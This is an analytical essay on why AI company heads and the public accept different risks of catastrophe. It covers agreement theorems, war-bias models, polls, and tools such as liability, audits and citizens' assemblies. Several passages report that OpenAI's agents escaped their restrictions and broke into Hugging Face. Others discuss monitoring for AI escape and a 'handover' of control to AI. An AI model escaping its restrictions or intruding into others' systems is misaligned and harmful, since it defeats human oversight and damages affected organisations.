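Altman's explanation of the public's hostility changed during 2026. In an August podcast he blamed AI developers, who he said had spent years talking about extinction and lost jobs and had not "done a very good job of explaining to people what the benefits are", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. This is close to the view that the two sides mainly disagree about facts, because it implies that people would be less hostile if they knew what AI could do for them. But he also mocked companies that promise gifts to "dear peasants" and wanted the industry to offer people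 more power and freedom, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*.

NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* reports that by early November Altman was pointing to Americans' scepticism of powerful people, which he thought was partly healthy but had "gone a little far". On November 16, nearly two weeks after voters approved dozens of restrictions on data centres, he described the fear differently. He said that offering people a cure for cancer and cheaper products is "a terrible sales pitch" if in return "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future", according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*. Soha's *Cha đẻ ChatGPT vừa giải thích tại sao mọi người lại ghét* reports that he also said he would refuse such a bargain and that people were right to be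 frightened of it.

If this diagnosis is right, better advertising of the benefits would achieve little. Suppose that Anna still values the cures and cheaper goods at 1, but counts losing any say over the future as a harm of 1.5. Success would then leave her worse off, so she would refuse any launch. If the industry convinced her that the benefits were twice as large, her net gain would be 0.5, and she would accept a risk of up to about 5%, half her limit without this worry.

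Some people in Silicon Valley call the moment when humanity passes control of its future to AI "the handover". According to Soha, many powerful figures there consider it inevitable and desirable. Many citizens would call it a catastrophe, which fits the usual definition, since that includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Two people could therefore agree on everything that AI will do and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because one counts the handover as a success. Surveys about the probability of a catastrophe can't separate this disagreement from a factual one unless they specify which outcomes count.

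Altman sides with the public on this point. He and Brockman say they strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If he means it, he and a worried voter want the same thing, and they disagree mainly about a factual question, whether OpenAI's present course leads towards a handover. But he has an interest in presenting the public's fear as a fear of other people's plans.

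Sam Altman and the public may disagree more about lesser harms. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made this argument in October, saying the benefits justify the harm. People who expect the same amount of harm can still disagree about how much to accept, and about whether those who suffer it need to be the ones who benefit.

Altman is also only one observer, with a stake in the outcome. His diagnosis fits AP-NORC's poll, in which people wanted human control of AI, but the most common worry about data centres in TrueDot's survey was the price of electricity. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* gives a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI angers people by using its money to fight democratic oversight. A voter who objects to that wants a say in the decision now, even if she accepts all of Altman's forecasts about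 medicine and prices.

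## Whether agreement on the facts would close the gap

Agreement on the facts would probably narrow the gap between leaders and the public without closing it. People who agree on every forecast can still choose differently, as Anna and Ben do in the earlier example. It is harder to say how much of the real gap would remain, because few experiments have informed people about AI and then asked them what policy they want.

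### When people should reach the same estimate

Game theory gives conditions under which leaders and citizens would have to agree on the probability of catastrophe. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability, even if they have seen different evidence, when two conditions hold. They must have the same priors, meaning the probabilities they would have given before learning anything. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

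Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose weighting is unknown, with every weighting equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimate to 1/2.

If each person may have tossed the coin several times, the listener learns less from an estimate. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so the listener can't tell how much evidence the estimate is based on. The theorem implies that they will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging revised estimates. Similarly, when a company head puts the risk from AI at 10%, a voter can't tell whether he has seen years of internal tests or is guessing. The voter would learn much more from seeing the tests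 than from hearing the number again.

Knowing each other's estimates also isn't enough to make two people agree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4, and the event happens in 1 and 4. The true situation is 1. The first person learns only that it is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of the event at 1/2, as she would if she learned that it was 3 or 4. The second person learns only that it isn't 4, so he puts the chance at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the two estimates still differ.

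If they announce their estimates in turn, they come to agree. Once the second person says 1/3, both know they are not in situation 4. If they were in situation 3, the first person would now lower her estimate to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, so the second person can rule out situation 3 and also moves to 1/2.

Leaders and the public are far from meeting these conditions. The process works only if people trust each other's stated probabilities, and a company head may have reasons to state a convenient one. Aumann also observed that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree about probabilities. They may have different priors, or each may suspect the other of bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard unpleasant information, which for the founder of an AI company would include evidence that his product is dangerous.

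Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would only make people's probabilities agree. People could share the same forecast of how many years AI will add to their lives and still disagree about how much risk those years are worth.

### Why leaders who agree on the odds may still fight

A similar problem arises in war. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli asked why leaders would fight if both knew each side's chance of winning and could pay each other to keep the peace. Their answer depends on political bias, which they define as a leader's share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country has at stake. A ruler who controls 1% of his country's wealth but would receive 3% of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does. The gains can include fame or power. The bias can also be below 1, such as when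 a president would lose office after a defeat.

In one of their examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10% of its wealth, and the winner also takes 40% of the loser's. A country that fights can therefore expect to gain 20 in spoils (half of 40) and to lose 30 (the cost of 10, plus half of 40). With B as the leader's bias, he wants war when

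B × 20 > 30

which is true when B is above 1.5. He may still accept a payment to stay at peace, and the model assumes that he benefits from payments in the same proportion as from spoils. He will then settle for 20 − 30/B. An unbiased opponent expects to lose 10 by fighting, so she will pay up to 10 to avoid it.

| First leader's bias | Second leader's bias | Least the first will accept | Most the second will pay | Result |
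|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no payment needed | no payment needed | peace |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | peace, with a payment of 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5 | 10 | war |
| 3 | 3 | no deal possible | no deal possible | war, which both want |

Nobody in the table is mistaken about anything. Leaders fight in the last two rows because of what they stand to gain.

Two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if they can make payments and keep their promises. Suppose one country has 40 and the other 160, with the same costs and an even chance of winning. On average, an attack would gain the poorer country 20 and cost the richer one 40, with the difference destroyed by the war. If the richer country pays the poorer one between 20 and 40 instead, both are better off than if they fight.

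But if the richer country pays 30, the poorer one has 70 and its neighbour 130, and the poorer country could still expect to gain 5 by attacking. Even unbiased leaders may therefore go to war if the promise of peace can't be enforced.

### What the war model says about AI

In the break-even rule, political bias multiplies a leader's gain from success. With Anna's values, a bias of 3 raises the highest acceptable risk from 10% to 25%. If the leader and the public agreed that the risk was 15%, he would go ahead and they would refuse. More evidence for the 15% figure would not change either decision.

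However, human extinction from AI would kill leaders along with everyone else, whereas in a war a ruler can send other people to fight, and countries that stay out may be spared. A leader's bias about extinction risk must therefore come almost entirely from the personal gains discussed earlier.

Shared losses also mean that a leader can represent his own country perfectly and still take too much risk for the world. Americans are about 4% of humanity. If they received 12% of the benefits from AI, their country would have a bias of 3 compared with the rest of the world. An American president with the same stakes as his voters would share that bias.

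Paying a leader to hold back is also harder, because a payment could not make him the creator of superintelligence. In the war example, if a leader with a bias of 3 valued a payment only as much as his country did, he would demand 30 instead of 10, three times what the other side would pay. But a government that prevents a rival's dangerous launch also protects itself, so it has a selfish reason to offer something.

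In the model, voters also have a reason to choose a leader unlike themselves. In the second row of the table, the first country receives 10 only because its leader is willing to fight. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time, finds that a country able to choose its leader will always choose one biased towards war. By the same logic, an American who wanted AI slowed down could prefer a president who seemed eager to race, hoping to win concessions from China. But few Americans vote based on AI policy, so this is unlikely to explain why Trump's position differs so much from theirs.

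### Disputes that information can settle

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies how politicians use science, distinguishes two kinds of dispute in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In one, "tornado politics", people want the same thing and need to know how to get it. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) adapts his example. With a tornado approaching, people can stay in a basement, which is fairly safe, or travel to a shelter, which is completely safe if they reach it in time. Everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast of the storm's path and timing can settle the choice.

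In "abortion politics", people want different things. Scientific facts matter somewhat, but each side tends to pick those that support its existing position. Pielke objects to treating one kind of politics as if it were the other, though he doesn't consider either better. He objects in particular to the "linear model", in which people must first agree on the science and will then agree on policy. The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* explains that this model fails when people's values differ.

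The argument over AI includes disputes about both facts and values. Better tests could settle, for almost everyone, whether monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to escape. Whether curing most diseases would justify a 10% risk of extinction is more a question of values, since a young, healthy person and a dying one could accept the same forecast and want different things.

Even questions that evidence could settle may stay open for a long time. Pielke writes that research often increases uncertainty, and that reducing uncertainty does not necessarily produce political agreement. But people can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on the science, as American Scientist notes in a review of his book. A voter who fears extinction and one who fears losing his job could both support outside audits of AI companies.

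### Telling people about the risk

The survey at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how much a single event can change people's estimates. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, reports that 89 of about 180 people in the audience answered surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

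| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers and experts arrived with similar estimates and left further apart, although they had all heard the same discussion. The newcomers probably had more to learn from it. They may also have given Soares's arguments too much weight, or the experts may have given them too little. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and only two of the ten experts changed their answer.

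The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. It also had no question about what companies or governments should do. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, and afterwards 96% did. The rise in the average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9% would also have little effect on most choices. For example, someone who would accept a risk of at most 10% should refuse at either level.

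People can become more worried about losing jobs to AI without wanting different policies. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on 2,440 American adults. They told some participants that AI able to replace many workers might arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no such forecast. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about job losses but did not change support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or giving everyone a basic income. The earlier dates generally had no more effect than the later ones.

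Menon and Zhang's experiment is the best evidence against the idea that agreeing on the facts would bring policy preferences together, because they assigned the forecasts at random. But the experiment concerned unemployment, and a credible warning of extinction might have a stronger effect. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* also dates the experiment to March 2024, when people had less experience of what AI could do.

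Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest another reason why new facts may not change policy preferences. If people already want strict rules because of jobs, privacy or their children, learning about extinction can't add much to their support. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, participants supported six proposed rules, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys public awareness of the danger, similarly finds that even some people who are unaware of it support a government-mandated pause.

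In August, the firm changed the evidence for catastrophe in its script. The July script had cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a break-in most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and a catastrophe that had sounded like science fiction now seemed plausible to them, including people whom the leaders' warnings had not persuaded.

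Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants were much harder to convince of the benefits than of the risks. Many didn't believe the script's claims about health, longer lives and the economy. If that is typical, the public might come to share company heads' fears more easily than their hopes, and wider agreement on the risk could make people less willing to accept fast development. But Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, and it doesn't report how many people took part, so its findings are weak evidence about Americans in general.

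### Perceived risk and the taste for safety

A much larger study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), compared people who already held different beliefs. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person repeatedly chose between two proposed sets of rules for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international).

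People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Respondents in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Across the whole sample, the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier, found its effects less predictable, or expected it to affect them more. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences.

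That pattern is consistent with beliefs about AI driving policy preferences. If they do, leaders who came to see more danger would want more safety. But the study randomly assigned only the proposals, so it can't show that changing someone's view of the risk would change what they want. Some people may dislike AI for other reasons and therefore call it both risky and in need of strict rules.

The study also found a smaller version of the gap between leaders and the public among its own respondents. Highly educated people, high earners, and managers and professionals each preferred safety less strongly than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg describe this comparison as exploratory. They looked at one characteristic at a time, so the difference could arise because these groups think the risk is lower, expect more benefit or hold different values. These groups also preferred government rules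 over company rules more strongly than others did, so they are poor stand-ins for company heads who want to regulate themselves.

### Letting people discuss AI

People may need longer than the minute it takes to read a forecast to change their minds about policy. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of citizens before and after structured discussions of a subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025, with 202 participants across the United States and a control group of 273. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The lab's *AI Wearables* project brought together 300 Americans and 250 Indians to discuss privacy and the control of wearable devices. Neither project tested how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in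 exchange for faster progress.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment on group discussion in which average opinion moved moderately, by 0.34 points, towards opposing one use of AI, facial recognition. Opinion also moved 0.33 points towards opposing work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), but hardly changed on federal funding for public broadcasting. It moved in the same direction in all three versions of the procedure, one of which used AI to help people reflect.

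All three versions included a discussion, so the changes can't be attributed to any one way of preparing for it. They do suggest that thinking longer about an AI technology doesn't necessarily make people more favourable to it. But the participants were ordinary citizens talking to each other, and a discussion that included company heads or senior officials would be a better guide to the gap, because they would have to explain their reasons to people with different stakes.

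A registered trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may provide more direct evidence. Cornell University's ethics board approved the trial in June 2026, and its planned sample is 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. Two groups of that size could easily differ by eight or nine percentage points by chance, so the trial could miss a modest effect on policy preferences.

### How leaders reacted to the incidents of 2026

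In 2026 decision-makers went through something like an experiment when they all learned that AI agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into other organisations' computers. Only some of them changed course. The full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out between late July and mid-August, so the table compares what leaders did before and after that period.

| Decision-maker | Before | After |
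|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI was preparing its largest training run | Paused training twice, called off a release and supported a slower pace |
| Amodei | Anthropic had called for a global pause in June | Called on companies to slow down and delayed his company's next main training run |
| Musk | Had put the risk at 10 or 20% and kept building | Endorsed Amodei's essay but expected research to continue at much the same speed |
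| Zuckerberg | Argued that the main question was who would use superintelligence | Signed the White House accord, while Meta kept spending heavily |
| Trump | Had ordered voluntary government checks of new models | Refused a slowdown but asked companies for audits and incident reports |

Altman's conduct changed the most. He and Trump responded very differently to the same events, but they could have done so even with identical values if they started with different beliefs.

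Suppose three leaders would each accept a risk of at most 10%. Before the break-in, they put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20%. They agree that a break-in like this is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it will turn out well. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, their estimates should rise to about 3%, 14% and 43%. Only the leader who started at 5% crosses the 10% limit and changes course. The leader who started at 1% still goes ahead, and the one who started at 20% should have refused even before the break-in.

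Trump may resemble the leader who started at 1%, because he doesn't share the fear that AI could escape human control. If so, his refusal to slow down is weak evidence about his values. The break-in can't explain Amodei's position, because his company had asked for a global pause before the break-in became known.

The leaders didn't have quite the same information or incentives either. OpenAI had its own records of what its agents had done, and it risked lawsuits and losing customers if they did it again. A president who read the same reports would have risked much less himself. The competitive pressure described earlier also complicates the comparison.

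The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence about how leaders respond to shocks than about why they disagree.

### What would reveal a difference in values

To show that leaders and citizens differ only in what they value, researchers would have to find that they made different choices while agreeing on

- the probability of catastrophe, and which outcomes count as one
- how large the benefits would be, when they would arrive and who would receive them
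- how much a delay would reduce the risk, and what rivals would do in the meantime

Leaders and citizens may never agree on all the facts, but researchers could ask both groups to assume the same ones. For example, they could describe an AI system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 healthy years to every person's life. Waiting five years would cut the risk to 5%, and every other country would wait too. Respondents would choose between launching now and waiting.

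Asking people whether they would launch an AI system based on their own estimates of its effects, and whether they would launch it based on a description given to everyone, would indicate how much of the gap comes from disagreement over facts. Suppose 80% of leaders and 30% of citizens would launch the system based on their own estimates, but 65% of leaders and 45% of citizens would launch it if they all accepted the same description. The gap would shrink from 50 points to 20. Disagreement over facts would account for the 30-point drop, if people reasoned from the description instead of their own forecasts.

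The 2024 survey on AI that can feel, described earlier, came closest to testing this, since researchers and the public made similar forecasts. But it didn't ask them to assume the same benefits or dangers, and few of the researchers would have been decision-makers.

The remaining 20 points could come from personal stakes or from moral views. To help separate the two, researchers could ask leaders what they would choose as ordinary citizens with no shares in an AI company, no public office and no part in the launch. If their answers matched the public's, their own stakes would be the likelier explanation. If they still preferred to launch, they would probably be willing to accept more risk on everyone's behalf, even with nothing extra to gain.

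## Whose risk tolerance should decide, and what could enforce it

If leaders and citizens can agree on every forecast and still accept different levels of risk, someone's limit has to prevail. At present it is the limit of whoever runs the leading company, or of a president who declines to restrain it. Opponents of this arrangement say nobody may expose others to a grave risk without their consent. Its defenders say that majorities can misjudge their own interests and that delay also leads to deaths.

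### Consent to a shared risk

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent affects the risks people accept. He used accident statistics to compare the risk of death with the estimated benefit, both for activities that people choose and for ones they can hardly avoid. For similar benefits, the chosen activities were roughly 1,000 times as dangerous, so Starr inferred that the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk when it is voluntary. If that ratio held for AI, someone like Anna, who would accept a 10% risk in a launch she had chosen, would accept only a 1 in 10,000 risk in one that a company imposed on her.

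The figure of 1,000 is weaker than it looks. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. His curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another method gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves, the two lines crossed, so the ratio depends on the level of benefit at which one measures it. Accident records also show how many people died, not how dangerous they thought the activity was. (Many drivers would be surprised to find cars among the involuntary risks.)

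Otway and Cohen still thought that being able to control or avoid a risk is important to whether people accept it. Nobody can avoid a risk of human extinction, so even a ratio much smaller than Starr's would put the public's limit for that risk well below what people might accept by choice.

Governments have already set numerical limits for nuclear power, which endangers people who never agreed to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Britain treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, aims to limit an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from reactor accidents to no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. It uses the same ratio for cancer. If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal comes to 1 in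 2 million a year. The goals are not a regulation, but they have influenced the NRC's decisions.

Musk's upper estimate, a 20% chance that AI ends humanity, is about 1.1% a year if spread evenly over 20 years. That is more than 100 times Britain's upper limit for nuclear power, and it would apply to everyone on Earth. A defender of fast development could reply that other power plants can replace a nuclear one, but there may be no substitute for AI in curing ageing. Under the break-even rule, a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. But the nuclear regulators chose their numbers openly, and the American ones kept to 0.1% although many in the industry preferred 1%.

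AI companies rarely state such a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which call for safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, and don't estimate how likely harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's rules 8% for defining risk tolerance because they never explicitly state one. It recommends that the company publish the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability for a given severity of harm.

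### The case against leaving it to a majority

According to *Risk Within Reason*, people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, and even scientists may not appreciate how much more it helps to tackle the larger one. Voters might therefore choose almost at random between risk limits as strict as those for nuclear power. This is less of a problem at the risk levels company heads have mentioned, since most people can tell 1 in 5 from 1 in 100.

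Slowing AI down could also harm people who would not agree to the delay. If AI medicine would have saved one in a hundred of the roughly 62 million people who die each year, a year's delay would lead to about 620,000 deaths that could have been prevented. Someone who insists on consent can answer that disease kills these patients, whereas a company that launches a dangerous system creates a new danger. Many people accept that distinction, though it would be little comfort to a dying patient. Neither side can claim everyone's consent, because some people would refuse the risk of fast development and others would refuse the delay.

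An American majority has no authority over the other 96% of humanity, whichever way it votes. But a vote to wait would still leave other countries free, in principle, to build advanced AI themselves, while a vote to launch would expose them to any resulting catastrophe with no way to opt out.

These objections are stronger against holding a referendum on every launch than against letting the public set the limit on risk. People who study AI are better placed to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which is a factual question, but a company head has no special expertise in how much risk a given benefit is worth. Nuclear regulation works roughly this way, with engineers calculating the risk and public bodies deciding how much is too much. With AI, nobody can yet calculate the risk in a way that both sides trust.

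### Elections

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, so politicians who want to stay in office have a personal reason to respect the public's limit on AI risk. That reason is weak for Trump, who can't run again. Elections also don't change company heads' hopes of a longer life or a place in history.

Before the midterms of November 2026, AI investors tried to use the same fear of losing office to discourage strict rules. Their campaign group, Leading the Future, copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a very large sum, attacking candidates who want strict rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Its main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million.

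*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future won that race but lost donor support as a result. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October.

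By late October, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, although Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash (HR NEWS, 2026). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future instead said that it considered money more effective in primaries, where candidates are less well known, and that it intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both explanations may be true. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to the group did spend $4.8 million on one contested race, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

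Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so these totals are poor evidence of what the money achieved. Some winners also proved unreliable allies. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. About half went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Voters had many reasons besides AI to reject Republicans, so the result doesn't show that spending is ineffective when AI is the only issue.

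The local votes on data centres were the industry's most direct defeat, but they restrict less than the headlines suggest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which counts slightly fewer measures than Lundry does, reports that several apply only to sites above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days. State law often protects already approved projects. A few measures go much further. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that voters in Kansas adopted a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift it.

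The measures may even enrich some owners. If new sites become harder to approve, existing ones face less competition and can charge higher rents, National Law Review notes. Investors nevertheless took the election as bad news. Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% and AMD's 17.3% in a sell-off after the vote, NDTV reports. The S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, fell too, by 4.4%, so fear of AI rules was probably not the only cause.

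Congress has held hearings and produced plans and bills since the election, but it has not passed an AI law on the scale that voters seem to want. As of December 2, there was still no comprehensive federal legislation (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans. A bill must also survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes.

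Some Republicans may supply those votes. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus with leaders from both parties. Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature, and in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask companies how they test models before release. A company head who cares about his reputation may dislike answering for a reckless decision under oath, but this puts only some pressure on him, and usually after he has made the decision.

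### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so its owners have a financial reason to avoid that harm. It works only up to the value of the company, because if the harm costs more than that, the company goes bankrupt and ordinary shareholders lose their shares but owe nothing more.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and would earn an extra $3 billion by launching a model now instead of doing another year of safety work. The table shows what it would choose for each of two possible disasters if it had to pay for as much of the damage as it could afford.

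| | Severe accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $50 billion | $10 trillion |
| Chance if it launches now | 10% | 2% |
| Chance after another year | 2% | 1% |
| Expected damage avoided by waiting | $4 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected payments avoided by waiting | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Choice that pays best | wait | launch now |

In the severe accident, waiting saves the company $4 billion in expected payments, more than the $3 billion it gives up. In the catastrophe, waiting is worth 25 times as much to society, but the company can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth, so waiting saves it only 1% of that, or $1 billion. The company would have to be worth more than $300 billion for waiting to save it more than it gives up. If everyone died, no one would be left to sue it.

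Compulsory insurance can help because the company pays before anything goes wrong. If the law required $1 trillion of cover against the catastrophe, a fair premium would be $20 billion for a launch now and $10 billion a year later. The company would then wait, because waiting would save it $10 billion. But an insurer would have to be able to pay out $1 trillion and to judge how dangerous the model was without a record of similar disasters. A government could instead charge the company a fee based on the estimated risk. This would work even for extinction, though people would still have to agree on the estimate.

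Two bills in Congress would let victims sue when AI agents break into their systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Companies can often afford to pay for that kind of damage. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Prosecutors could then act on an illegal launch before it led to a disaster.

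Liability, insurance and fees change how much money owners stand to gain or lose. They don't reduce the fame of being first or the hope of a longer life. A head of government who wants national prestige pays none of these costs. Prison would threaten company heads personally, but only if the law applied to them and they expected prosecutors to enforce it.

### Evaluators who could stop a release

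An outside evaluator with the power to delay a model takes the final decision away from the company that made it, without changing the company's motives. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September have access to the companies but cannot delay a model.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, comes closer. Crowell & Moring report that it would require independent audits and allow the secretary of commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This puts the burden of proof on the government. Suppose the public's limit is 10% and evaluators can say only that the risk is between 4% and 15%. Under an emergency power like this one, the company would probably go ahead with the model. If it needed permission first, it would have to wait, which is closer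 to what most voters tell pollsters they want for AI smarter than humans.

Officials have interests of their own. The secretary of commerce works for the president, so the secretary's power to stop a model would be of little use if the president wanted fast development. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the present secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. An independent agency with fixed terms of office would be harder to pressure. Private auditors may hesitate to anger a company that pays them.

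States could keep some power to stop a model if the federal government failed to act, but a federal law may remove that power. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues.

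A national evaluator also can't delay a foreign rival, so this instrument works best alongside an international agreement.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen group of people who hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation. An assembly could choose the highest acceptable risk for a stated set of benefits, and evaluators could then judge whether a model stayed within that limit. Few members would own much of an AI company or expect to be remembered for building AI, so their personal stakes would be close to the average citizen's.

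A randomly selected assembly can still get the public's view wrong. If 60% of the public would reject a given risk, an assembly of 151 people would have a majority against it about 99% of the time. If only 52% would reject it, that falls to about 70%. Discussion may then change members' minds, as intended, but it also gives influence to whoever selects the speakers.

The same method could also represent the rest of the world. About six of the 151 members would be American if the assembly were drawn at random from all of humanity. Haggstrom's minimum is the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which would be easier to estimate with such an assembly than to obtain through a global vote. But leaders who wanted to go ahead would still have reason to ignore the result unless a law or treaty made it binding.

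### Payments for waiting

Governments could also try to make waiting worthwhile for the leaders. The company head in the earlier example can launch now at a 10% risk or let a more careful rival launch next year at 8%. If being first is worth 0.3 to her, launching now is worth 0.27 and waiting 0.2, so she launches. A guaranteed reward worth slightly more than 0.07 would persuade her to wait.

Financial incentives may work for managers and engineers, such as bonuses that depend on passing safety reviews. They are likely to work badly for founders, who are so rich that more money would add little to their lives. A founder who wants glory might respond better to public credit for waiting, and a president might welcome a treaty he could sign before his term ended.

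Paying people to delay something dangerous also gives others a reason to build something dangerous. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the winner will share the profits, so that losing matters less. In the race model described earlier, the leading team can be more careful when its rivals mind losing less. The agreement would have less influence on a founder who mainly wanted to be first.

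No payment can give an 80-year-old leader the years that he might lose by waiting, though faster progress in ordinary medicine might.
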